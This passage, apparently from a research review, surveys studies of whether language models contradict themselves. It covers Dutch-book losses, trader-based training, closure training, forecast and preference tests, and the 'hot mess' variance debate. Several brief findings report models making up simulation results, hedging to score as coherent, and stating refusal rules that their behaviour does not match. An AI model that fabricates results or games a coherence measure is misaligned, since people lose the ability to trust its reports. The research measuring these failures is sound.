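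These theorems are again about worst cases. They imply that any family of fast, compact models fails on some inputs, but they don't give the length of those inputs or how often an agent will meet one. Lin and colleagues leave open whether the limit applies to most such problems or only to specially built ones. Training improves average performance on its mix of questions, so a model could fail on every contrived formula and still be nearly coherent on everything its users ask. This argument is convincing for ordinary use but weaker when an opponent picks the questions, because the opponent can look for ones the training mix left out.

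Lin and colleagues also describe models that avoid the limit, but with tradeoffs. Some look up answers in a store that grows with the data, which takes memory. Others write hidden symbols before committing to an answer, roughly as reasoning models do, which moves the compute back to when the question is asked.

A language model can predict the next word quickly, but finding the most probable complete text, or conditioning exactly on a property of the whole text, is still hard (*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, 2026). For example, a model that writes delivery reports word by word may have to add up the probabilities of a vast number of possible reports to find out how likely it is to mention rain.

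### A perfect predictor with two prices

The limits discussed so far come from a shortage of compute or memory. Dragonevskiy proves that next-word training can leave contradictions even in a model with plenty of both, because of what the training rewards.

Suppose that half the texts about a new bridge come from an author who always writes that it is safe, and half from one who always writes that it isn't. The author who trusts the bridge writes formally 70% of the time, the other only 30%. A hundred texts would look like this:

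| | Formal style | Casual style |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is safe" | 35 | 15 |
| "The bridge is not safe" | 15 | 35 |

A perfect next-word predictor gives "the bridge is safe" a probability of 35/50 = 0.70 after a formal opening and 15/50 = 0.30 after a casual one. In either style, the probabilities of the claim and its negation add up to 1. But a bettor can sell the model a ticket on the claim for 0.70 after a formal opening and buy it back for 0.30 after a casual one. The payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps 0.40, or 0.20 per unit staked, whether or not the bridge is safe. More data of the same kind only brings the model closer to 0.70 and 0.30.

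One objection is that style is real evidence about the author, so it is rational to use it. Dragonevskiy agrees, but argues that a user's choice of style, format or language is not evidence about the bridge, because the user is not a random draw from the people who wrote the training texts. The argument applies only to wordings that the people running the system regard as equivalent.

The objection and the answer seem to address different questions. A probability of 0.70 is a good prediction of how the text will continue but a bad estimate of whether the bridge is safe, and the model loses money only when somebody uses that number to judge the bridge. The theorem also covers only next-word prediction, whereas companies train their models further before releasing them. Dragonevskiy's earlier finding that small models assign different probabilities to a claim in Russian and English formats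 fits the theorem, but as Dragonevskiy says, explaining an earlier result does not test it. An agent could also ask itself the question in both styles and average the answers to 0.50, using twice the compute.

Contradictions can arise within one style too. Asher and Bhar (2024) point out in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* that a language model spreads its probability over strings of words, not over claims. "The bridge is safe" might get 2% and "the bridge is not safe" 1%, with the rest going to every other sentence, even though the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. (Asking a yes/no question and rescaling the two answers avoids the simplest form of this problem.) Their remedy calculates negation outside the network, using a rule that gives "not *A*" one minus the probability of *A*. It raised accuracy by 13% on one test of inference with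 negation and by 91% on another, without any training on negative sentences. A rule like this takes almost no compute, but somebody has to write one for every logical word.

### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy's remedy adds a penalty that compares answers with each other. The model gives probabilities for a batch of related claims, a trader places the most profitable bets against them, and training reduces both the trader's profit and the model's errors on known facts. The trader belongs to the weakest class, so it can bet on a claim and its negation, or on one claim in two formats, but not on three claims at once.

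The first experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights. After 1,000 training steps, the median guaranteed loss on negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a copy trained on facts alone. But two of the four runs lost accuracy as they became coherent. A model can collapse into answering 50% to everything, or into giving confident answers that agree with each other but have little to do with the facts, and a trader who bets only on logic can't profit from either.

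Dragonevskiy then added a calibration term, which penalizes the squared error of the model's probabilities on claims with known answers. The trader's profit got a smaller weight, and each run kept its best intermediate version. Averages over ten runs:

| | Untrained | Trained on facts only | With trader and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Mean loss on one claim in two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
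| Mean loss on chains of comparisons | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 0.553 | 0.832 | 0.848 |
| Accuracy on questions about chains | 0.730 | 0.940 | 0.914 |

A loss of 0.28 means the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to about 1.56 or 0.44. At a loss of 0.0015, they add up to within 0.003 of 1. The slightly lower accuracy on chains is well within the variation between runs. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance.

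Some of this improvement comes from the calibration term, which without the trader cut the loss on negations from 0.282 to 0.118, a factor of 2.4. Adding the trader cut it by a further factor of about 80. For claims in two formats, calibration alone did not reduce the loss (0.137), so the whole gain came from the trader.

The model never trained on bets about chains of comparisons (if *A* is higher than *B* and *B* than *C*, then *A* is higher than *C*), which combine three claims. Coherence still spread to these bets in all ten runs, although Dragonevskiy had predicted that it would not spread from pairs to triples. The average loss ended below that of the untrained model. In the earlier experiment, the loss on two claims and their conjunction stayed where it had been in the untrained model. Dragonevskiy concludes that the benefit extends to bets that share the training bets' vocabulary,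 since the chains used the same comparisons as the pairs in training.

A second small model, Phi-3.5, gave similar results on negations. When "not" was worded in a way not seen in training, the copy with a trader had a loss of 0.0052, against 0.126 for the copy without one. With the familiar wording, the first copy's loss was below 0.00001. Most of the coherence therefore carries over to new wording, though a little depends on the exact phrase.

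Training was less stable in a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. One of the four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. Four more runs, with less weight on the trader or more on calibration, all avoided collapse, so the settings may only need retuning for each model size. The loss on negations fell from 0.118 to zero and the loss across formats from 0.059 to 0.030, but these low losses partly reflect extreme confidence, since probabilities near 0 and 1 can be consistent with each other whether or not they are right.

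In all these runs, the trader was given the links between claims. In free text, finding those links is probably the larger job. Dragonevskiy tested whether a trader could learn to find them by replacing the perfect trader with a small network that chose among four real bets and four bets on unrelated claims, using only the prices and surface features such as wording. The network learned to put 75% of its stakes on the real bets, up from about half. The model became about as coherent as it had with the perfect trader, but its accuracy on chains was lower, at 0.735.

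The method takes little compute, since 1,000 training steps on a small add-on to the weights were enough. But the test questions came from the same family of templates as the training questions, and nobody has tried the method on free text.

### Training on consequences

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train a language model on its own reasoning. The method prompts Llama-2-7B, an open language model, to write statements that follow from a starting statement and others that contradict it, and to judge how likely each is to be true. A program then finds the most probable way to label the statements true or false that is consistent with these implications and contradictions, and the model trains on the result.

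Suppose the model gives 60% to "country music began in Britain", 20% and 30% to two of its consequences, and 90% to a rival statement, "country music began in the United States". There are two cases to compare:

- If the starting statement is true, so are the consequences, and the rival is false: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0036.
- If it is false, the others can take their likelier values: 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.20.

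The program marks the starting statement as false, although the model had leaned towards calling it true. It needs to check only two cases, the starting statement being true or being false, because every link passes through that statement. Treewidth would matter again in a wider web of consequences with loops, but Akyürek and colleagues used only one layer of consequences.

On 250 pairs of similar statements, one true and one false, the untrained model labeled both true in 34.4% of the pairs. Training cut this to 19.2%, or to 12.0% when the generated statements were all contradictions. Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points, to 73.0%.

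The method also helps a model absorb new facts. After ordinary training on ten invented changes to the facts, Llama answered 0.7% of questions about their consequences correctly. Closure training raised this to 30%. With 1,000 changes, the gain was smaller, from 4.1% to 15.4%. Language models that learn "*A* is *B*" often fail to learn "*B* is *A*", and closure training helped with this too. When the model had learned who a child's parent was, its accuracy at naming the child from the parent rose from 2.2% to 48.3%. When it had learned statements that began with a person's name, its accuracy at naming the person from the description rose only from 3.7% to 10.7%.

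### Other kinds of consistency

A model can also contradict itself by describing its own behavior wrongly. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (*Self-CTRL*, 2026) trained a language model to imitate 100 biased coins. For half of them, the model was shown only sequences of flips, never the bias, and the biases it stated afterward matched its own flips poorly. The researchers then rewarded the model for stating a bias that made its own flips likely. On ten coins left out of this step, R² (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no better than always giving the average) rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about as high as with direct training on the true biases of the other coins.

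In the same work, a separate auditor model read a language model's stated rules for refusing requests and tried to predict its refusals. Training raised the auditor's success rate from 36% to 92%. A mismatch between stated rules and refusals has a similar cause to the two prices for the bridge, though it isn't incoherence in the Dutch-book sense. In both cases, ordinary training scores each answer alone, without comparing it to others. Pres and colleagues can train either the description or the behavior, so someone still has to decide which to correct.

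Coherent examples can help a model even if nobody is betting against it. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) tried to steer models towards the values of particular groups, such as the people of one country, by showing the models examples of the group's opinions. To get the examples, they had a program search for answers that a language model could predict well from one another, instead of asking the group. Coherence here means mutual predictability, a looser condition than the absence of a Dutch book.

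With a large Llama model, these examples worked as well as the group's real answers. Accuracy was 71.7% with the examples and 71.2% with the real answers on one set of survey questions, and 81.9% and 81.0% on another. When Mahbub and colleagues altered the examples so that just as many were correct but fewer fitted together, accuracy on both sets fell by about eight points. The method needs a capable model, and it made one small model worse on three of four benchmarks. It also didn't significantly help with the opinions of Nigerians or Russians.

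### Updating within a conversation

General-purpose language models also have to update their probabilities as evidence arrives. In October 2026, Filbry, Melo and Gal tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* with invented worlds, so that no model could have memorized the answers. Each world has eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gives every probability needed, and after each result the model states its new probabilities for the eight classes. After six results, the exact answer depends on 48 likelihoods, one for each pair of class and result.

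Models that had to answer immediately did badly. They also used their beliefs to choose the next experiment, and the probability they ended up giving the correct class was at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian agent's. With reasoning switched on, recent models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, matched the exact agent's performance. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors.

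A harder version has no formula for the likelihoods. The models identified the need for a simulation, but when they couldn't run one, they sometimes made up results. When given a Python environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a suitable simulation and matched the exact agent.

So training had given these models a procedure to carry out when asked a question, rather than answers they could retrieve in a single pass. They often wasted compute by re-checking a correct result for thousands of tokens. Training still spares people the work of writing the procedure, but the models need compute to carry it out for each question.

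Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books in forecasts of real events. In almost every comparison, more than half of the 30 scenarios contained a contradiction when a model answered related questions in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma. The samples are small and stronger models exist, but the results suggest that a model that can see its earlier answers mostly keeps to them. Filbry and colleagues recommend giving agents an explicit record of their beliefs that lasts across conversations. An agent with such a record has to compare new claims with old ones, and training can't make those comparisons for claims that don't exist yet.

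### What would settle it

Nearly all the successful training so far has used groups of two or three claims, so the most useful experiment would vary group size. Researchers could train copies of one model, each against traders that combine a different number of claims (2, 4, 8 or 16), and record how much training each copy needs before its guaranteed loss stays below, say, 0.01. People who had no part in the training would have to write the test questions in their own words, and some of them should be allowed to look for the model's weak points after training ends.

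If the training needed rises gently as a group of claims grows, a company can do most of the work of making an agent coherent in advance. If each extra claim multiplies the training needed, the P/poly results are a fair guide to ordinary questions as well as contrived ones. Comparing answers to the same questions with and without reasoning, using the same total compute, would show how much of the work is better done after a question is asked.

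## Whether more capable models are more coherent

If growing compute makes coherence feasible, more capable models should already contradict themselves less. Several groups tested this in 2026 and got different results, partly because they measured different things and called them all coherence.

| What the researchers compare | An example of incoherence | An easy way to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of linked claims | 70% for rain and 50% for no rain | Give 50% to every claim and its negation |
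| Choices between outcomes | Choosing A over B, but B over an improved A | Ignore the improvement |
| Choices with a deadline | Choosing a payment that arrives too late | Always take the earliest payment |
| Repeated attempts at one question | A different wrong answer each time | Give the same wrong answer each time |

A model can pass any of these tests without being useful, so a better score from a larger model needs a second look.

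### Fourteen questions about a stock

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar ran the most direct test of whether models' probabilities are coherent. They showed fifteen models a stock's last 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range or combination of ranges. The four ranges were below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and above 1, which combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. Each model estimated the probability of each event in a separate session. The test covered 100 stock-date pairs.

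In one especially incoherent set of answers, the range from −1 to 0 got a probability of 40.00% and the range from 0 to 1 got 38.33%, but the combined range got 81.67% instead of their sum, 78.33%. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole makes (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3 = 0.011 per unit staked, whatever the stock does.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, had the lowest average guaranteed loss, at 0.002. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.199, which is what a forecaster loses if its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1.4. The other models fell in between, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are newer than GPT-OSS-120B. So on these questions, a year of progress at the frontier had not produced a more coherent forecaster than GPT-OSS-120B. Even that model had a guaranteed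 loss of 0.001 or more on 48 of the 100 pairs, about twenty times what rounding could explain.

This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the first view, in which coherence rises steadily with capability. Each model ran with its provider's default reasoning settings, so some may have thought much longer than others. Andrews and Sarkar also caution that the ranking might change with other subjects or prompts.

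An older model could also be more coherent because it uses a simpler method. Suppose 9 of the 60 returns were below −1, 21 were between −1 and 0, 21 were between 0 and 1, and 9 were above 1. A model that only counts will answer 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%, and 70% for the two middle ranges together. These answers are consistent because they come from the same counts, even though the model never compares them. A model that also adjusts the counts for recent news may adjust them differently in each session, so its answers may be inconsistent.

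Two experiments on GPT-OSS-120B fit this explanation. Adding the counts to the prompt lowered the guaranteed loss, and telling the model to count and then apply its judgment raised it considerably. Nobody has tested whether the same explanation accounts for the newer models' worse results.

Across the fifteen models, coherence went with accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The scores ran only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' ranking by accuracy closely matched their ranking by coherence, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this is arithmetic. A guaranteed loss of 0.199 on 14 questions adds at least 0.199² / 14 = 0.0028 to the average squared error, which is about a seventh of the whole gap between the best and worst scores. The rest suggests that whatever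 makes a model a better forecaster usually makes it more coherent too, which is what the first view predicts. (Some of the newer models may have seen these returns in training, which would flatter their accuracy.)

### What lowers the loss, and what raises it

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the way they asked GPT-OSS-120B the same 14 questions:

| Change | Guaranteed loss | Requests to the model |
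|---|---|---|
| Ask five times and average the answers | Slightly lower | 70 instead of 14 |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower | 7 |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher | 7 |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero | 1 |
| Add a news headline about the company | Much higher | 14 |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Up to about ten times higher | 14 |

Averaging repeated answers barely helped because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Its contradictions were between stable answers to different questions, so repeating a question mostly wastes compute.

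Asking about all 14 events at once removed nearly all the incoherence and took fewer requests. The model could consider the events together and make its answers fit. Coherence therefore took almost no extra compute here, which is good evidence for the first view. The result also agrees with Filbry and colleagues' finding that models mostly keep to their earlier answers within one conversation.

However, the method depends on knowing in advance which questions will come up, and the number of possible questions grows very fast. Two days of returns have 16 possible outcomes, which combine into 65,534 events. The model could instead give a probability for each outcome and calculate the probability of any event from those, but that means writing out the table of possible worlds again, and for thirty days the table would have about 10¹⁸ entries.

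Linked questions raise the loss even when the number of questions stays the same. Andrews and Sarkar tested this with sets of eight questions. Four asked for the probability that a stock would land in each of four ranges, and four asked about that stock and a second one together. In the linked sets, the four joint questions covered every way for the first stock to land in one range, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the other sets, each joint question used a different range, so the probabilities didn't have to add up to any particular value. The extra equation raised the average loss by 0.001. Linking two days instead of two stocks raised it by 0.002, about as much as the model's loss on the original 14 questions.

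Predictions about the distant future were also less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the loss was between 0.007 and 0.008, three to four times as high as for the next day's return.

The effect of irrelevant remarks is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes that only clever opponents matter. The two remarks that raised the loss most were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a note that the requester's gut feeling was around 70%. Mentioning a phone battery at 70%, or having had coffee that morning, also raised it significantly. If a remark about 70% moves every forecast a tenth of the way towards 70%, an event at 30% goes to 34% while its opposite stays at 70%, so the two add up to 104%. The guaranteed loss is then 0.02, ten times the model's usual average.

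Anyone can do this by adding a sentence, so a model that is safe from weak bettors on neutral questions may not be safe from a weak bettor who also words the questions. Deleting such remarks before answering would take very little compute, but deciding what to delete is hard. A headline about the company also raised the loss, and a good forecaster should read it.

### Small models that rarely contradict themselves

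Dragonevskiy measured four small open models before training any of them against a trader. Three were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, and the fourth was SmolLM3, with 3 billion. The questions covered real facts, such as capital cities and the heights of mountains, and invented ones. Dragonevskiy had decided beforehand to close the project if the median guaranteed loss, over all the main rules of logic together, was below 0.05 for every model. It was far below for all four, but breaking the figure down gave a different picture:

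| | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Qwen, 3 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss, main rules together | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Median loss on negations, Russian yes/no | 0.472 | 0.177 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| Median loss on negations, English true/false | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| Mean loss on one claim in both formats | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |

In the top row, the larger Qwen models look almost perfectly coherent. But a model can get a low figure there by being sure of everything. If it is certain that *A* is false, that *B* is false, and that "*A* and *B*" is false, it satisfies the rule for conjunctions whatever the facts are. The negation rule is harder to satisfy this way, because a model that is certain that *A* is false and that "not *A*" is false gets a loss of 0.5, the highest possible.

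Dragonevskiy later found that the two larger Qwen models were nearly certain in almost all their answers. The model with 7 billion weights gave a probability above 95% or below 5% in about nine answers out of ten, on invented facts as well as real ones. The smallest Qwen model gave less extreme probabilities. Some of the apparent increase in coherence with size is therefore an increase in confidence, and guaranteed loss alone is not enough to separate the two.

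The 7-billion-parameter model contradicted itself most on topics where it had the least knowledge. Its median loss was 0.000 on bets about capital cities, 0.43 on bets about which of two mountains is higher, and 0.48 on bets about the lengths of rivers. When it lacked the answer, it evidently gave near-certain but incompatible responses.

SmolLM3 did better. It was much more confident about real facts than about invented ones, so overconfidence may come from how one company trains its models rather than from size. The measurement is also easy to get wrong. In Dragonevskiy's first run, the Russian letter labeling one of the options was also the first letter of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the answers, and the run had to be discarded. The bets between formats exposed the mistake.

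A model can also avoid contradictions by never committing to an answer. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, gave four small models 204 logic problems, each with some premises and a conclusion. For each problem, they asked each model whether the conclusion follows and whether its negation follows. Consistent premises can't imply both, so the probabilities of the two "yes" answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. They may add up to less, because in 62 of the problems neither follows.

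| Model | Average excess over 1 | Problems with a definite answer | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 0.698 | 79.4% | 34.3% |
| Phi-2 | 0.195 | 41.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.166 | 30.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.025 | 7.4% | 38.2% |

Doubling the size of Qwen2.5 cut the contradictions by 85%, and accuracy fell slightly. The larger model said "no" to both questions in more than 90% of problems, whether the conclusion followed, its negation followed, or neither did. The pattern was milder in Llama models, where going from 1 billion to 8 billion weights halved the excess and cut the share of definite answers from 57% to 40%.

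Mohammad and Hasan argue that if a company penalizes contradictions but not silence in training, a larger model may learn to hedge instead of reason, and this will look like progress on the usual tests. They tested only small models, and in the stock forecasts the more coherent forecasters were also more accurate, which suggests that bigger models are not simply hedging. Their concern is still a good reason to report a second number with any measure of coherence, such as accuracy or how often the model commits to an answer.

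### Choosing between outcomes

The claim that coherence emerges with scale comes largely from a 2025 study of preferences by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They asked language models to choose between two statements at a time from a list of 510, covering 30 kinds of outcome. The choices were stable and transitive, a utility function fitted them well, and larger models were more coherent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar summarize these results in *Incoherent Values* (2026) but object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They think the better test is whether the same preferences carry over to new cases.

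The method is to improve one of the options. Suppose a model is offered a new concert hall or a law that gives a rare frog some protection, and it chooses the law. It should then also choose a law that gives the frog stronger protection over the same hall. If it prefers the stronger law to the weaker one but chooses the hall over the stronger law, its choices are circular.

Ajayi and colleagues turned statements from Mazeika's list into ladders of seven versions, from worst to best. A stronger model checked that each step was a clear improvement, which left 100 of the 146 ladders. They then had the tested model choose between each version and 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, and recorded how often it chose the version. A model that chose the seven versions 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% of the time would pass. If it chose the fifth version only 48% of the time, it would fail, because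 it chose the fourth more often.

The models knew which versions were better. When they compared two versions of the same statement directly, they agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time. Against the outside statements, they passed the test only 59.5% of the time on average:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
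| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model was less coherent than the middle one, with or without reasoning, and an 8-billion-weight Llama model passed 60% of the time. Reasoning made more difference than size. The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning was more coherent than the largest one without it, although GLM-4.5 got worse when it reasoned. This suggests that compute makes preferences more coherent when it is used to reason about the question than when it is used to build a bigger model.

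Ajayi and colleagues suspect that smaller models may gain coherence from distillation, a method that trains a small model to copy a larger one. If so, comparing models of different sizes within a family would be a poor way to measure the effect of scale alone.

A model can pass without responding to improvements in the law at all. If it always chooses the concert hall, every version of the law scores 0%, and the model passes because the score never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best pass rate, and its average curves were noticeably flat. A separate statistical test found a rising trend in only 58% of its comparisons with reasoning on, against 77% for the average model. Reasoning also made rising trends rarer in all three GPT-5.4 models while their pass rates went up. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from models settling on one side and ignoring the improvements. That can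 be rational if the frog matters far less than the concert hall, but the pass rate doesn't show whether a model has ignored improvements that should have changed its choice.

The test may also be too harsh. A model with a preferential gap between the law and the hall, like the person choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, could pick the law one time and the hall the next without contradicting itself, even if the law has improved in the meantime. The forced choice leaves no way to express such a gap. But the models usually chose the same option nearly every time in a given comparison, which suggests that they did have a preference.

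Reasoning raised the models' pass rate from 68% to 89% on questions about life and species, but only from 38% to 39% on questions about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about freedom and religion, so the training texts conflict and the models reproduce the disagreement. This is similar to the model with two prices for one bridge, and reasoning seems to do little to fix it. If that is right, thinking longer mostly helps a model apply values it already has, and contradictions on contested subjects will remain even with more compute.

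### Payments that arrive too late

A test with deadlines gave the clearest difference between weak and strong models. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline for the money. If the deadline is between one and five years away, only the smaller sum can arrive in time, so a model that takes the larger one is choosing an option that can't achieve its goal.

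About half the time, Qwen3-4B, the small model studied most closely, chose the payment that would arrive too late. Its choices depended on the order of the options, and raising the larger sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made practically no difference. Only frontier models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose the payment that would arrive in time 95% or more of the time.

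This result supports the first view. A model that makes this mistake loses out even without a bookie, because it doesn't get paid in time. This test is also the easiest, with only one constraint to check and two options, so a coherent answer takes very little compute. The smaller Claude models got their high scores with a simple either-or rule that stopped working when the deadline was further off.

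In a separate test of how much models discount future rewards, step-by-step reasoning made a Qwen model with 4 billion weights discount them more and one with 8 billion discount them less, so reasoning did not simply make preferences over time more stable.

### Ten attempts at one question

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of capable AI will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a muddle. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

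error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the model's error that comes from variance.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Score each attempt by giving 1 to the option the model chose and 0 to the others, and add up the squared differences from the right answer. For ten attempts:

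| The model's answers | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The best of the three has the highest error-incoherence, because its few mistakes are slips.

Variation in a model's answers is a different quantity from the guaranteed loss. A model that always gives rain 70% and no rain 50% never varies, yet a bettor can make a guaranteed profit from it every day. GPT-OSS-120B was close to this case on the stock questions. Variation can also create a Dutch book if a bettor buys from the model in a session where its price is low and sells to it in one where its price is high. But a model can have either problem without the other.

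In the main study, Hägele and colleagues tested models that were at the frontier in the summer of 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included hard science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. When the researchers split the attempts at each science question into a longer and a shorter half, answers from the longer half varied more, although both halves were about equally accurate.

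Hägele and colleagues sorted general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, a rough guide to difficulty. Larger models, up to 32 billion weights, made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and stayed flat or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy.

Researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a curved surface by moving downhill. Larger networks had less bias (systematic error) and less variance (inconsistent error), but bias fell faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

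Hägele and colleagues think that small random errors build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them, and averaging several attempts is one way to do that. When they averaged o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and the bias stayed the same. For the middle model in the example, averaging ten attempts would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.072 and more than halve the total error, but it would take ten times the compute. Averaging did almost nothing for GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts because they had almost no variance. An agent also can't average over ten attempts at an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

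Giving models a larger reasoning budget also reduced error-incoherence slightly, except for Claude Sonnet 4. But a model was most erratic on the attempts where it happened to reason for longer than usual.

### The dispute over the hot-mess study

RobertM soon criticized the study in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, mainly for its use of the word "incoherent". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue a goal. Under the study's definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent, even though it hardly ever fails. The definition also counts a broken model that gives the same answer to everything as perfectly coherent. A very powerful AI could therefore count as more incoherent than a human and still be good at achieving its goals.

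RobertM also disputes the results on size, noting that in Google's Gemma 3 models error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. In this view, the experiment with the downhill walkers is no guide to what a capable AI will want, because the small networks failed for lack of skill, not because they were pursuing a different aim.

A second critique, *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the finding on reasoning length. It suggests that, for some questions, a long argument may be able to make more wrong answers plausible than a short one can. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

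One of the researchers replied to RobertM that calling the quantity "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and in the revised blog post Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's last author, apologized for the blog post, saying he and his colleagues had written it too hastily, but he still thinks RobertM is wrong about the paper itself.

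The critics seem right about the word, and the concession settles that part of the argument. The finding on long tasks still matters for agents that work for weeks, since most of their remaining failures may be erratic. It doesn't show that these agents will contradict themselves more often as they improve, because erratic error can fall even while its share of total error rises. The finding gives some support to the broader argument that capable minds remain full of conflicting drives, but it has very little bearing on Dutch books.

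### A comparison that would separate the views

The measurements support the first view where the constraints are few and visible to the model. Frontier models account for a deadline, and a single request made 14 forecasts consistent with each other. The evidence on linked events and contested values supports the second view, since neither size nor reasoning helped much there. The third view predicts that models will avoid losses on simple bets but remain vulnerable to complicated ones. The evidence for this is mixed, because some of the largest losses came from very simple bets, such as those on a claim and its negation or on one claim in two languages.

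Two of these experiments varied compute on its own. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same models, and Hägele and colleagues changed reasoning budgets and trained small networks of several sizes on one task. Neither study measured the guaranteed loss. Andrews and Sarkar did, but their fifteen models also differ in training data, reasoning settings and company, any of which could explain the ranking. Dragonevskiy's three Qwen models come from one family, but the largest has 7 billion weights. A cleaner test would use one family of models, trained by the same method on the same data, with the largest using perhaps a thousand times the compute of the smallest. Each would answer sets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 linked questions in separate sessions, first with the same amount of reasoning for every model and then with more reasoning for larger models. The researchers would report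 accuracy and the share of definite answers alongside the guaranteed loss, so that a model wouldn't be judged coherent merely because it was certain or declined to answer.

Larger models have also learned more, so the test should include sets of claims in which the number of links grows with the model's knowledge. For each model, the researchers could collect every claim it has learned about a subject, such as one port's shipping trade, and look for the largest guaranteed loss in the whole collection. If that loss falls as the models grow, the first view is right about the trend. If it falls on the fixed sets but rises on the growing collections, the work of staying coherent is growing faster than the compute, as the second view predicts.

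A test of the third view would also have each model play the bettor against the others, and would measure how much compute a bettor needs to find a sure win of, say, 0.05 against each model. If that amount grows faster than the compute the models use to answer, tolerated incoherence is getting safer with scale. If a model can find such a bet against a copy of itself with less compute than the copy used to answer, limiting the class of opponents offers little protection.

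## What it costs to tolerate incoherence

If an agent's incoherence gives opponents a sure win of 0.05 per unit staked, the harm to the agent depends on how many people bet against it, from none if nobody does to a great deal if thousands do. This harm is the loss side of the cost ratio, and it is hard to measure.

### Three ways to score a contradiction

The raw profit from a Dutch book is useless as a measure of incoherence because, as Filbry and colleagues point out, a bettor can make it as large as they like by multiplying every stake. Any measure needs a limit on the bets, and researchers have chosen different ones. The guaranteed loss used so far limits the total stake to one unit. In *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021), De Bona and Staffel limit each bet to one unit but allow any number of bets, a choice Staffel had defended in 2019. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane divide the sure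 loss by the money that one side has to put up.

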